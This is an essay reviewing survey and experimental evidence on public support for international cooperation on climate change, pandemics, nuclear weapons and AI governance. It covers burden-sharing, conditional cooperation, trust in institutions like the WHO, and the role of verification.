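Someone can trust an institution and still refuse to pay for its work. Surveys about cooperation, such as those by Global Nation and the Rockefeller Foundation, rarely give respondents a cost. But climate researchers have told people what an agreement would cost, varied who else pays and sometimes asked people to give up real money. Most of the good evidence on burden-sharing (how countries divide the costs of a common effort) therefore concerns climate change.

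### What a price does to support

Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes. Eighty-nine percent wanted stronger political action, though saying so didn't commit them to paying anything. According to *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), the researchers interviewed 129,902 randomly sampled people by telephone or in person, so the result doesn't depend on who joins online panels.

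Measuring how fast support falls as costs rise requires asking about more than one cost. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) varied the cost in a conjoint experiment. The final version was published in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*. In the summer of 2012, the polling company YouGov showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States four pairs of climate agreements each. Household costs ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of national output. For an average American household, 1 percent came to $107 a month.

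| Change in the agreement | Effect on how often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Household cost of 1 percent of national output instead of 0.5 percent | −10 points |
| Household cost of 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent | About −25 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to 7 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 points |
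| Medium penalty for missing a target instead of none | −2 points |
| High penalty instead of none | −5 points |

Cost mattered most, but people may not have been weighing actual sums of money. An extra £10 a month lowered support by 6.3 points in the United Kingdom, while an extra $10 lowered it by only 1.7 points in the United States. Each step on the cost scale was £15 a month in the United Kingdom and about $53 in the United States, more than twice as much money, yet a step lowered support by about 9 points in both countries. People seem to have judged an agreement's cost against the others on offer. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how much people would pay, though it is still a good guide to which agreements they prefer.

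Exempting poor countries from all costs was unpopular. Dividing costs according to past emissions, dividing them according to current emissions, and asking rich countries to pay more than poor ones all raised support by about the same amount. The result for past emissions is odd, because rich countries produced nearly all of them, so poor countries would pay almost nothing. Respondents may have liked the principle that polluters pay, or they may not have realized which countries produced most of the emissions.

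People preferred to have an independent commission, rather than national governments, monitor an agreement. Giving that role to the UN or the campaign group Greenpeace put off people who were unenthusiastic about climate cooperation in general, perhaps because they expected both to push for deeper cuts. A low penalty for missing targets, equal to about $11 a month per American household, made agreements more attractive in France and Germany but not in the other two countries.

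Bechtel and Scheve also asked how people would vote on each agreement in a referendum. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), a Stanford University summary, reports that better design turned majority opposition into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, it raised support from 29 to 47 percent, still short of a majority. Jordan also attributes a 15-point gain to the increase from 20 to 80 countries, but in Bechtel and Scheve's 2012 paper, a gain that large required 160 countries.

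### Would people pay if others didn't?

Conditional cooperators contribute to a common effort if others do too, while free-riders contribute nothing whatever others do. If most citizens think like conditional cooperators, a government can build support for a costly policy by persuading other countries to join, but it may lose that support if those countries drop out.

People might care about other countries' contributions because a wider effort is more likely to work, or because it seems fairer. Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both motives. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 160 increased support by 20 points among people who already favoured costly climate cooperation, and presumably wanted it to succeed, but by only 9 points among the rest.

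The researchers used a game to study fairness. Two respondents would win gift cards, and each could give some or all of the card's value to the other. The researchers would double any gift. If both cards are worth $100 and both winners give everything away, each ends up with $200. If only one does, that person is left with nothing and the other has $300. Before anyone won, respondents said how much they would give in return for each possible gift. Those who matched the other person's generosity most closely were almost twice as sensitive as the rest to the number of countries in a climate agreement.

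Conditional cooperators act on what they expect others to do, and they may expect too little. Andre and colleagues asked people what share of their compatriots would give 1 percent of their income. Our World in Data reports that the average guess across countries was 43 percent, that 69 percent said they would give, and that people guessed too low in every country. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that everyone in the 69 percent will pay only if at least half the country does. If they expect only 43 percent to pay, none of them will, even though enough people are willing.

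This gap could hold cooperation back, but it probably overstates the problem. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate how common a popular view is. Some respondents may also have guessed how many of their compatriots would actually pay, rather than how many would tell an interviewer they would, and 43 percent might be closer to the true share who would pay. The question was also about fellow citizens, while support for a treaty depends partly on what people expect of other countries.

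Most people say they would not withdraw their support for climate action if other countries did too little. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79 percent of people wanted their side to do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, and 21 percent wanted it to do only as much as others did. In a World Bank poll of 16 mostly developing countries, 86 percent wanted their country to act whether or not other countries reached an agreement.

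People can easily give a noble answer to questions like these because neither includes a cost. In the World Bank poll, people who expected action to raise energy prices were at least as willing to act as those who didn't, which is somewhat reassuring. But they might be less willing once they saw the increase on their monthly bill.

Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans how the United States should respond if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. The average didn't fall when other countries burned more. When they burned slightly more, 7 percent of respondents became less willing to conserve, but 9 percent became more willing, often to compensate.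 More than half gave the same answer in every scenario. Democrats were over-represented among the respondents, but Republicans reacted in much the same way.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic Provision of Global Public Goods*, found a similar asymmetry in China and the United States. People who learned that other countries were cutting emissions became more supportive of further action at home, but learning that other countries were increasing emissions did not necessarily make people want their own country to do the same.

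This is encouraging for an agreement in trouble, but the asymmetry depends on the starting point. Read in the other direction, the American scores fall from above 70 to 53 when other countries go from large cuts to none. A major power leaving a successful agreement might reduce support elsewhere by removing an effort people had come to expect. However, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer argued in a 2019 article that broken commitments were unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris climate agreement.

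If citizens won't relax their own efforts to cut pollution in order to punish a country that cheats, threatening to do so will not deter anyone. Tingley and Tomz found more support for punishing cheats in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially when a polluter was violating a treaty. A government that wants to discourage free-riding may therefore find it easier to threaten trade restrictions than more pollution.

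Other researchers argue that foreign contributions do affect public support. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a national carbon tax. Support was 53 percent among people told only about their own country and 59 percent among those told that other major economies would introduce the tax too. Mentioning other countries made almost no difference among people who read that experts expected the tax to prevent little of the damage from climate change.

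A second experiment by the same researchers, which added the United States, varied what households would pay at home and abroad. Raising domestic costs from the lowest to the highest level reduced support by 25 points when people in other countries paid very little, and by 21 points when they paid a great deal. High costs abroad therefore made domestic costs easier to accept, but reduced their effect on support by only about a sixth. Respondents also disliked higher costs in other countries, which would not be expected if they hoped to free-ride.

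These results conflict less than they first appear to. If around a fifth of people follow what other countries do, they could produce a six-point rise while most people's views stay the same, and a rise of that size could decide a close vote.

How governments make promises also seems to matter. Leaders often offer to cut emissions only if others do too. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, a set of three experiments in ten major emitting countries, suggests that such offers do little to persuade foreign publics. In the experiments, only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy in other countries.

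### Would rich countries pay poorer ones?

Many climate agreements would require rich countries to pay more than they get back. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) tested opinion on one such plan, called the Global Climate Scheme. It would cap the world's emissions and make polluting firms buy permits at auction. The proceeds would fund an equal cash payment to every adult worldwide. Rich countries emit more per person, so the average person there would pay more in higher prices than they received.

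In 2023 the researchers explained these losses, with amounts, to 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and tested whether they had understood. Seventy-six percent of the Europeans and 54 percent of the Americans supported the scheme. Among the Americans, 74 percent of those who had voted for Joe Biden supported it, compared with 26 percent of those who had voted for Donald Trump.

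Spelling out the cost probably lowered these figures. In an earlier survey of 20 countries, the researchers asked about a worldwide carbon quota without saying how countries would share it. In the high-income countries, 84 percent of people with an opinion supported the quota. When the researchers told people what they would pay under a carbon tax that could have much the same effect, support was 49 percent. People may also dislike the word "tax" or doubt that a tax would reduce emissions, so cost doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference. Trust in government and political leaning were among the strongest predictors of support for the tax.

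Questions about foreign aid also measure conditional cooperation. Sixty-two percent of respondents in the five Western countries wanted their country to give more aid, 17 percent unconditionally and 45 percent with conditions. About half of those who set conditions, or about 22 percent of all respondents, said that other rich countries must give more too. This is close to the share of conditional cooperators that Tingley and Tomz found. More people cared that the aid reach those in need than that other countries give more.

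World Inequality Lab (2025), a research centre on inequality, announced that another survey by Fabre, covering 11 countries including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia, had again found strong support for global climate and redistributive policies. Stötzer and Zimmermann (2026), in *Morality and Climate Policy Attitudes*, found that Americans with more universalist morals, who care about distant strangers almost as much as about people close to them, were more likely to support international burden-sharing.

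Self-interest affects support too. In Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve's *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (2017), people who worked in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less supportive of climate cooperation than people in cleaner ones. So a majority can support sharing costs while opposition is concentrated among workers who expect to lose more than their neighbours.

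### Are these promises worth anything?

The main objection to all these findings is that respondents don't have to pay what they promise. Someone who tells an interviewer they would give 1 percent of their income can feel generous without giving anything. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. The 69 percent of respondents in Andre and colleagues' survey could be sincere, and many of them could still vote against the tax.

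Fabre and colleagues used several methods to check whether support for their scheme was genuine. They estimated support at 62 percent with a list experiment, compared with 65 percent when they asked people directly. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that few people exaggerated their support to look good, but a list experiment can't detect people who sincerely say yes and would change their minds once they had to pay.

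They also asked whether people would sign a petition for the scheme. Signing would still have cost people nothing, but the researchers had told them that the head of state's office would learn how many agreed. Support fell by 7 points in Europe, to 69 percent, and didn't change significantly in the United States.

Questions about elections required people to weigh the scheme against other things they wanted. Adding it to a progressive party's platform did not significantly change the party's support in four of the five countries, but raised it by 11 percentage points in France. When people divided 100 points among six policies, an average of about 17 each, the scheme received 15 in the United States and 23 in Germany. These results make it unlikely that support is insincere, but also suggest that few Americans would choose a candidate because of the scheme.

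A political campaign might reduce support more. The researchers showed one group of Americans three arguments for the scheme and six against it, and support was 11 points lower than in a control group. Just asking people to think of pros and cons lowered it by 7 points. Another group learned that 54 percent of Americans had supported the scheme in the previous survey. About half of each group supported it, so correcting people's beliefs about others did not produce a large majority. But 54 percent is not a very surprising figure, and correcting a bigger misperception might be more worthwhile.

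A few studies involved real money. Fabre and colleagues entered respondents in a lottery for $100 and asked what share of the prize they would give to a poor person if they won. Europeans offered as much to someone in Africa as to someone in their own country, while Americans offered 3 percentage points less to someone in Africa. But only one respondent would win, so promising the whole prize cost each person less than two cents on average.

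Andre and colleagues compared answers to the 1 percent question with real donations to a climate charity in a sample of 2,000 Americans. This comparison can show whether people who say yes donate more than people who say no, but not whether they would pay 1 percent of their income every year, because a one-time donation is a much smaller commitment.

Agreements may also fail when people have to act on them. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025), Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim found that voluntary agreements didn't lead participants to emit less. Agreements may need some way to hold people to them.

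Hypothetical bias makes the overall levels of support less reliable than the differences in support between agreements. If respondents overstate their support, they probably do so for agreements with 20 countries as well as those with 160, so the difference between the two can still be roughly right. The effect of cost is an exception. People probably mind a hypothetical cost less than a real one, so experiments may understate how much support a government would lose by raising taxes.

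### Does the evidence apply to other threats?

Pandemics provide the best test outside climate policy. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, Nair and Peyton (2022) modelled their experiments on Bechtel and Scheve's. They surveyed 5,965 Americans in 2021, when vaccines were plentiful in the United States but scarce in poor countries.

The results were similar to those for climate. Raising the cost per household from $1 to $20 lowered support by 18 points, while raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 170 increased it by 11. Support was about 7 points higher when rich countries paid more than poor ones than when rich countries paid for everything. People rejected the agreement 54 percent of the time when the United States paid three quarters of the bill, and 60 percent of the time when it paid the whole bill. Who enforced the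 agreement made little difference overall, but it mattered more to people with nationalist views.

People again seem to have judged costs against the alternatives. A second experiment gave costs as national totals. People chose the cheapest agreements, which would have cost the United States $6.25 billion, 61 percent of the time, even though that is about $52 per household, well above the $20 that was so unpopular in the first experiment. A government could probably make the same contribution look large or small by choosing how to present it.

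Pandemic agreements can also require people to share scarce supplies such as vaccines. Two thirds of respondents wanted enough vaccines for Americans even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. When respondents chose between two potential recipients, being American raised a person's chance of being chosen about as much as having a high rather than low risk of serious illness. They chose low-risk Americans 52 percent of the time and high-risk foreigners 49 percent of the time.

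Nair and Peyton also gave people a $10 bonus, and the median person in the control group donated $5 of it to COVAX, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries. Only 38 percent were willing to sign a petition asking Congress to spend more on pandemic assistance abroad. Some people may be happy to give money themselves but not want their government to give it for them, which would make donations a poor guide to support for a treaty. Arguments about the economic benefits of worldwide vaccination increased support slightly, by about a sixth of the difference in support between Republicans and Democrats.

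This evidence probably applies less well to nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Under a climate or pandemic agreement, countries mostly contribute money or supplies, while under an agreement on weapons or AI, they may have to give up an advantage over a rival. People who keep cutting emissions when others pollute more lose little, because burning more coal themselves would not protect them. They might well think differently if another country were building more missiles, since matching it could seem like the only way to stay safe.

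## Does trust in an institution raise support for what it does?

People who trust an international institution are more likely to support its work, but it is hard to tell how much of that support comes from trust. Experiments have shown that WHO advice can change people's minds about a policy, but not that raising trust in the WHO would have the same effect, because researchers have rarely found a way to change trust and measure the effect on support.

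### One correlation, several explanations

In ComRes's 2017 survey, people who were confident in the UN were 12 points more likely than others to want a new organisation with the power to enforce decisions. Trust may have caused that gap, since someone who expects international officials to behave properly has less to fear from giving them power. But support could also cause trust. A person who likes a proposed pandemic treaty may think better of the WHO for proposing it.

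A politician's policies can affect how much people trust them. In seven experiments with 4,215 adults in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, people trusted leaders who would share vaccines abroad more than leaders who put their own country first. Even the more nationalistic participants did. Participants learned about the policy before they judged the leader. A popular treaty might improve the WHO's reputation in the same way.

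Internationalism could also lead people both to trust an institution and to support what it does. In the invented example below, 1,000 people say whether they trust the WHO and whether they support a pandemic treaty that it would run.

| | Trust the WHO | Don't trust the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Internationalists who support the treaty | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Other people who support the treaty | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
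| Everyone who supports the treaty | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Trust in the WHO makes no difference to support for the treaty among internationalists or among other people. The bottom row, which combines the two groups, shows support 30 points higher among those who trust the WHO only because internationalists are more likely both to trust it and to support the treaty.

The usual remedy is to compare people with the same level of internationalism, but surveys measure internationalism imperfectly. Suppose a survey misclassifies a fifth of the people in each cell of the table. Among the people it classes as internationalists, 77 percent of those who trust the WHO now support the treaty, compared with 55 percent of those who don't. Trust still has no effect in this example, but 22 points of the original 30-point gap remain after controlling for internationalism. Controlling for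 internationalism can also hide part of trust's effect, if trusting the WHO turns some people into internationalists.

### What surveys of trust show

Americans' trust in the WHO follows the pattern in the table. Bayram and Shields (2021), in *Who Trusts the WHO?*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans about the organisation's competence and integrity during the COVID-19 pandemic. Democrats, liberals and people who favoured international cooperation were more likely to trust the organisation, while Republicans, conservatives and nationalists were less likely to. Most of these traits would probably also predict a person's view of a pandemic treaty, whatever they thought of the WHO.

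Bayram and Shields also found that people who trusted the WHO's competence were more likely to take health precautions, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations. Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, mattered more. This is some evidence that trust in an international body affects what people do, but precautions protect the people who take them. Someone might wash their hands because the WHO recommends it without wanting the WHO to influence their country's border policy.

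Data from Kobayashi and Heinrich's *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations* (2025) show a common cause more directly. They surveyed about 3,000 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States about banning travel during a disease outbreak, which the WHO generally advises against. In both countries, people with isolationist views had less confidence in the WHO and were also more likely to support a ban, even compared with people of the same party and ideology. A correlation between low confidence in the WHO and rejection of its travel advice would therefore partly reflect isolationism.

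Social trust is another possible common cause. In 11 of the 14 rich countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2020, people who thought most others could be trusted were more willing to have their country compromise with others on major issues. In Belgium, 74 percent of them were willing, compared with 46 percent of people who thought most others couldn't be trusted. People who trusted others also viewed the UN more favourably in all 14 countries, so opinion of the UN and willingness to compromise would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

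The effect of trust in an international institution is difficult to separate from the effect of trust in national authorities. *A Cross-National Analysis of Trust and Support for Pandemic Response Measures* (2025) uses surveys from Europe and Africa to show that people with more political trust were more supportive of policies to manage the health risks of COVID-19. If people judge the WHO by institutions at home, an apparent effect of trust in the WHO could be an effect of trust in authority generally.

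A common cause can also hide a real effect of trust on support. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, which covers 40 countries, reports that the pandemic significantly damaged confidence in the WHO. A severe outbreak could plausibly also increase support for international rules on pandemics. The worst-hit countries would then have low trust and high support, so a comparison between countries would suggest that trust doesn't raise support, even if it did within each country.

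These surveys cover health precautions, domestic policies and general attitudes rather than support for a treaty. Trust in the WHO might not divide people over the real treaty as neatly as it would over the invented one. Governments approved a Pandemic Agreement at the WHO's annual assembly in May 2025, with 124 states in favour. CIVICUS's *Pandemic Agreement* says it lacks enforcement mechanisms and binding commitments on fair access to vaccines, and that a decision on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens was postponed. Someone who trusts the WHO might think this agreement too weak to be worth much, and someone who distrusts the WHO might accept it because it gives the organisation so little power.

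### Does the WHO's advice change minds?

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes by randomly choosing who hears from an institution. Kobayashi, Cilizoglu and colleagues (2023), in *No Entry in a Pandemic*, did this in December 2020 with people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a hypothetical disease outbreak in a neighbouring country and said whether they would support closing the border. Some also read that the WHO recommended against closing borders. Others read this recommendation and a reminder that their country had agreed to follow such guidance under the International Health Regulations, rules that 196 states accepted in 2005.

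| What people read | Change in support for closing the border, UK | Change, US |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO advises against it | −13 points | −11 points |
| The WHO advises against it, and the country agreed to follow WHO guidance | −23 points | −20 points |

These are big effects for a sentence or two of text, especially when most people's intuition favours closing the border. But almost half of the larger effect came from the reminder about the country's own commitment, which could persuade people who don't trust the WHO. They may have thought their country should keep its word, or assumed that governments wouldn't have agreed to follow bad advice.

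Trust also can't raise support for an institution's advice if people never hear the advice. In 2020, nearly every government restricted travel against the WHO's recommendation, and the public mostly approved. Kobayashi and colleagues checked 66 English-language news outlets in six countries and found almost no coverage of the recommendation in the first six months of the pandemic. So even people who trusted the WHO completely might have supported closing the border because they didn't know the WHO opposed it.

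In a 2025 experiment, Kobayashi and Heinrich showed people a fictional news story in which the government was leaning towards a travel ban during a flu outbreak. The story varied in whether the opposition party supported or criticised the ban and whether it mentioned WHO guidance against one. When the opposition criticised the ban, adding the WHO's guidance lowered public support by about 0.3 standard deviations. The guidance had at least as large an effect when the opposition supported the ban. The WHO therefore seems able to persuade people without a domestic ally, though it may need one, such as an opposition party, to bring its advice to the public's attention.

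People moved closer to the WHO's position, but their confidence in it barely changed in any version of the story. That makes sense if they already had some trust in the WHO and treated its advice as information. The experiment changed the message while trust stayed about the same, so it can't show what effect more trust would have. Comparing people who trusted the WHO beforehand with people who didn't would be more revealing, but Kobayashi and Heinrich asked about confidence only after people had read the story.

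Endorsements from other experts can often have the same effect. *Assessing WHO's influence* (Matsumura, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 832 people in Canada, 1,474 in Japan and 1,001 in the United States. It took place in November 2020, before any of the three governments had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. Each person evaluated five pairs of hypothetical vaccines, with randomly assigned endorsements from all, some or none of the WHO, the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation.

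The WHO's endorsement made people willing to get vaccinated sooner, but so did the other three endorsements, by about the same amount. The WHO's endorsement also mattered less when others had already endorsed the vaccine. This suggests that people wanted reassurance from a credible source and didn't much mind which one. If so, a fall in trust in the WHO might do little harm while other respected bodies give the same advice, but a lot of harm when the WHO is alone in giving it. A treaty is different, because if it puts the WHO in charge of inspections, another respected body such as Oxford University can't carry them out instead.

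An experiment with 2,865 Americans came closer to changing trust itself. It varied whether information about COVID-19 came from the WHO or from domestic health officials, and whether people also read about the WHO's professionalism. Overall, people found the two sources about equally trustworthy. Political independents trusted the WHO's information more, particularly after reading about its professionalism. So describing an institution can raise trust in its information, at least among people without a firm opinion, but whether that trust increases support for a treaty still needs testing.

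### Does more authority cost an institution support?

Experiments don't clearly show that the public turns against an international body when it gains power over national governments. Many politicians assume that it will, and the usual example is Britain's vote to leave the EU.

In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. They described a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries, leaving out the UN's name because it might provoke strong reactions. Depending on the version, the conference made decisions by consensus or by majority vote, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. People then said whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to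 make decisions.

Neither change made a significant difference on average. People who read about majority voting and automatic effect were more likely to say that their country had no control over the policy, so they had understood the changes, but they didn't think noticeably worse of the conference.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments have more room to give international bodies authority than people commonly assume. This may be true, but their results are too imprecise to give much reassurance. When the strongest version of the conference is compared with the weakest, the German results are compatible with anything from a 3-point rise to a 15-point fall in the share of respondents who agreed that it served an important role. A 15-point fall would be a serious political problem. In the United States, the range is from a 13-point rise to a 5-point fall.

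In the same data, people who thought that the conference left their country with no control also considered it less legitimate. This correlation doesn't prove that losing control puts people off, because legitimacy didn't detectably fall when the researchers increased the sense of lost control. Perhaps people who already disliked the conference were quicker to complain that it left their country powerless.

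In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) asked people in the same two countries to compare pairs of hypothetical organisations that differed in authority, purpose, procedures and performance. The result was less encouraging: extensive authority over member states lowered confidence. The format may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier experiment. People who see a powerful organisation beside a weak one will notice the difference, while each person in the earlier experiment saw only one version of the conference. A real treaty campaign is probably more like the side-by-side comparison, since opponents will make sure that voters notice any loss of control.

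Climate change may also be an unusual subject. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports the results of Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg's experiment by subject. Every quality they tested affected confidence in the IMF, which represented economic governance. In security, only democratic procedures and democratic results affected confidence. None of the qualities affected confidence in the UN's climate convention. People may approve of a body because it works on climate change, and not care much how it operates. Anderson and colleagues' results may therefore be weak evidence about an institution that inspects weapons or laboratories.

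All these experiments measured opinions of the institution. Three others measured support for cooperation itself, on air pollution that crosses borders in Europe. About 3,000 people in Germany and as many in the United Kingdom took part. Participants received different information about how countries would reach and carry out an agreement, and about its results, such as how much it would cut pollution and what it would cost. Both kinds of information affected support.

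People were less tolerant of poor results when the procedure was also poor, but the promise of good results did little to change their view of the procedure. Fair procedures could therefore help an agreement survive disappointing early years, much as Easton expected a reservoir of goodwill to do. But people may have been responding to fairness itself rather than to any increase in trust, since a person can prefer a fair agreement without expecting anything in particular of the officials who run it.

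### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a rare chance to study opinion of a real agreement on a catastrophic risk. A majority of UN members adopted it in 2017, and it forbids countries to possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or help others build them. None of the 122 states that voted for it has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's for protection. Critics argue that it has no effective way to check whether countries have disarmed.

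Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence but is also the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports an August 2019 survey of 1,333 people there. All of them read a short description of the treaty. One randomly chosen group then said straight away whether Japan should join. In that group, 75 percent were in favour, just under 18 percent were opposed and 7 percent were undecided.

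The other four groups each read an argument against joining before they answered. One group read that the treaty might undermine the American protection that Japan depends on, another that it was a weak institution without an effective way to verify disarmament, and a third that it might damage the existing treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The last group read a false claim that 74 percent of people whose answers to other questions matched their own opposed the treaty. The researchers later told everyone about the deception.

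None of the arguments measurably changed support for joining the treaty, which stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group. With fewer than 300 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 7 points, but it would have detected a large one. Even among supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, whose leaders rejected the treaty, 72 percent of those who read no argument wanted Japan to join.

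Americans were much easier to persuade. Baron and his colleagues report that in a parallel experiment in the United States, support for the treaty fell by nearly 20 points when people read either the argument about security or the one about weak institutions. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) adds that the messages had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. Americans could still want a world without nuclear weapons while deciding that this treaty was a bad way to get there.

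Japanese opinion is probably firmer because people there have thought more about nuclear weapons. Every August the country commemorates the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and survivors have campaigned for the treaty. People who feel strongly about an issue have less need to ask whether the institution is any good.

But the level of Japanese support depends on how the question is asked. A 2019 poll by the broadcaster NHK found 66 percent support. In February 2025, ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, asked 2,000 people, offered a neutral answer, and found about half in favour of joining. Opinion might also have shifted between the two polls, but many people who say yes when they must choose will pick a neutral option if they can. Baron and colleagues also described the treaty's aims before asking, which may have made it more appealing.

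### Can inspections replace trust?

Many arms control experts would say that the question of trust is misplaced, because trust is unnecessary if inspectors can catch cheats and other countries can punish them. On this view, a government facing a suspicious public should improve the treaty's verification instead of the institution's image.

A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose a voter is considering a treaty under which her country and a rival both scrap some missiles. She values the treaty at 10 if the rival complies. If the rival cheats and nobody notices, she loses 15, but if inspectors catch it early, she loses only 3. Let *q* be the chance that the rival complies and *d* the chance that inspectors catch it if it doesn't. The treaty is worth having if

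10*q* > (1 − *q*) × [3*d* + 15(1 − *d*)]

Without inspections, *d* is 0 and she needs to be at least 60 percent sure that the rival will comply. If she expects inspectors to catch nine out of ten cheats, she needs to be only 30 percent sure. Inspections can therefore halve the trust in the rival that the treaty requires.

But how sure she needs to be of the rival depends on how well she expects the inspectors to do. If she thinks they are timid or controlled by powerful countries, and puts their chance of catching a cheat at only one half, she needs to be 47 percent sure of the rival. More than half of the benefit of inspection is then lost, even if the inspectors are in fact excellent. Verification mostly replaces the need to trust the rival with a need to trust the inspectors. A country that can check with its own satellites depends less on inspectors, but its citizens then have to believe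 their own government.

American support for the nuclear ban dropped when people read that the treaty had no effective way to check compliance, which fits the idea that people care about verification. But the same argument included the claim that the treaty was a weak institution, so it may also have lowered trust in the institution. The argument about security lowered support just as much. The Japanese result counts against the idea, because people there read the same criticism and still supported the treaty.

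Bechtel and Scheve found that people prefer an independent commission to monitor climate agreements, which suggests that who monitors them also matters. But when Nair and Peyton studied Americans' views on pandemic aid, they found that the choice of enforcer made little difference except to people with nationalist views, who are often the people a government most needs to win over.

Monitoring may reassure people less than experts expect. Research on how the public judges whether states will keep their promises has found that intrusive monitoring alone doesn't make people more optimistic, but the power to impose sanctions does affect their expectations. Yet sanctions require authority over member states, and in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment, such authority lowered people's confidence in an institution. The power to impose sanctions could therefore make people more likely to believe an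 institution can enforce agreements, but less likely to welcome it.

A bolder version of the argument is that distrust creates demand for strong institutions. People who expect other countries to cheat have the most to gain from a body that can stop the cheating, and people who think their own government can't solve a global problem may look for one that can. Ecker-Ehrhardt (2010), in *Problem Perception and Public Expectations in International Institutions*, points out that scholars often defend international authority as better at solving such problems, but have seldom asked whether ordinary citizens see it that way.

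Two results from earlier surveys fit this idea. Most people without confidence in the UN still wanted a new enforcement body, and support for a world parliament was strongest in the least free countries. Neither survey asked people for their reasons.

Pew's 2020 data are evidence against the idea that distrust makes people want strong institutions. People who think that most others can't be trusted were less favourable to the UN and the EU than trusting people were. In most of the countries they were also less favourable to NATO, even though it exists because its members don't trust certain other states. In Denmark, 59 percent of distrustful people viewed NATO favourably, compared with 83 percent of trusting people. Distrusting other people isn't the same as distrusting foreign governments, however, and a survey with separate questions about the rival state, the inspectors and the treaty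 would be a fairer test.

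## Who would people trust to govern AI?

Inspections reassure people only if they trust the inspectors, and advanced AI has hardly any inspectors yet. No international body has the kind of access to AI laboratories that the International Atomic Energy Agency has to nuclear sites. So researchers studying whom the public would trust to govern AI can ask about either hypothetical bodies or existing powers, such as the EU and the United States, that don't govern AI globally.

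One early experiment on AI rules did not test whom people would trust to govern AI. For *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), Ehret showed pairs of algorithms to 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China in 2019, and asked which one in each pair to prohibit. The algorithms differed in whether they threatened jobs, discriminated or collected data without consent, among other things. Respondents were not told who would enforce the ban.

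### National or international rules?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries on proposals for AI rules. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. They covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Participants first read that each country would set national rules for itself, while many countries would agree on international ones.

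A proposal's purpose mattered far more than its other two features. People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They favored government rules over company rules, and international rules over national ones, by only about 3 points each.

Including pairs in which both proposals had the same feature makes these gaps smaller. When people chose between an international proposal and a national one, the gap was about 5 points instead of 2.9, so they picked the international proposal about 53 percent of the time. When the choice was between safety and innovation, they picked safety 61 percent of the time.

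The purpose of AI rules matters more to people than whether the rules are national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that, when governments write the rules, people would choose national safety rules 56 percent of the time and international innovation rules 47 percent of the time. An international agreement that mainly served the AI industry would probably be less popular than domestic safety laws.

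When people rated the proposals separately on a scale from 1 to 7, they slightly favored nearly all of them. The estimated averages for the eight possible combinations range only from about 4.5 to 4.8. Even the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, scores above the neutral point of 4.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that international coordination is more likely to last politically, while national approaches may meet more public resistance. Their results give much stronger support to a similar claim about safety. Making a proposal national instead of international lowered its average rating by only 0.06 points, which seems too small a difference to make anyone resist a law.

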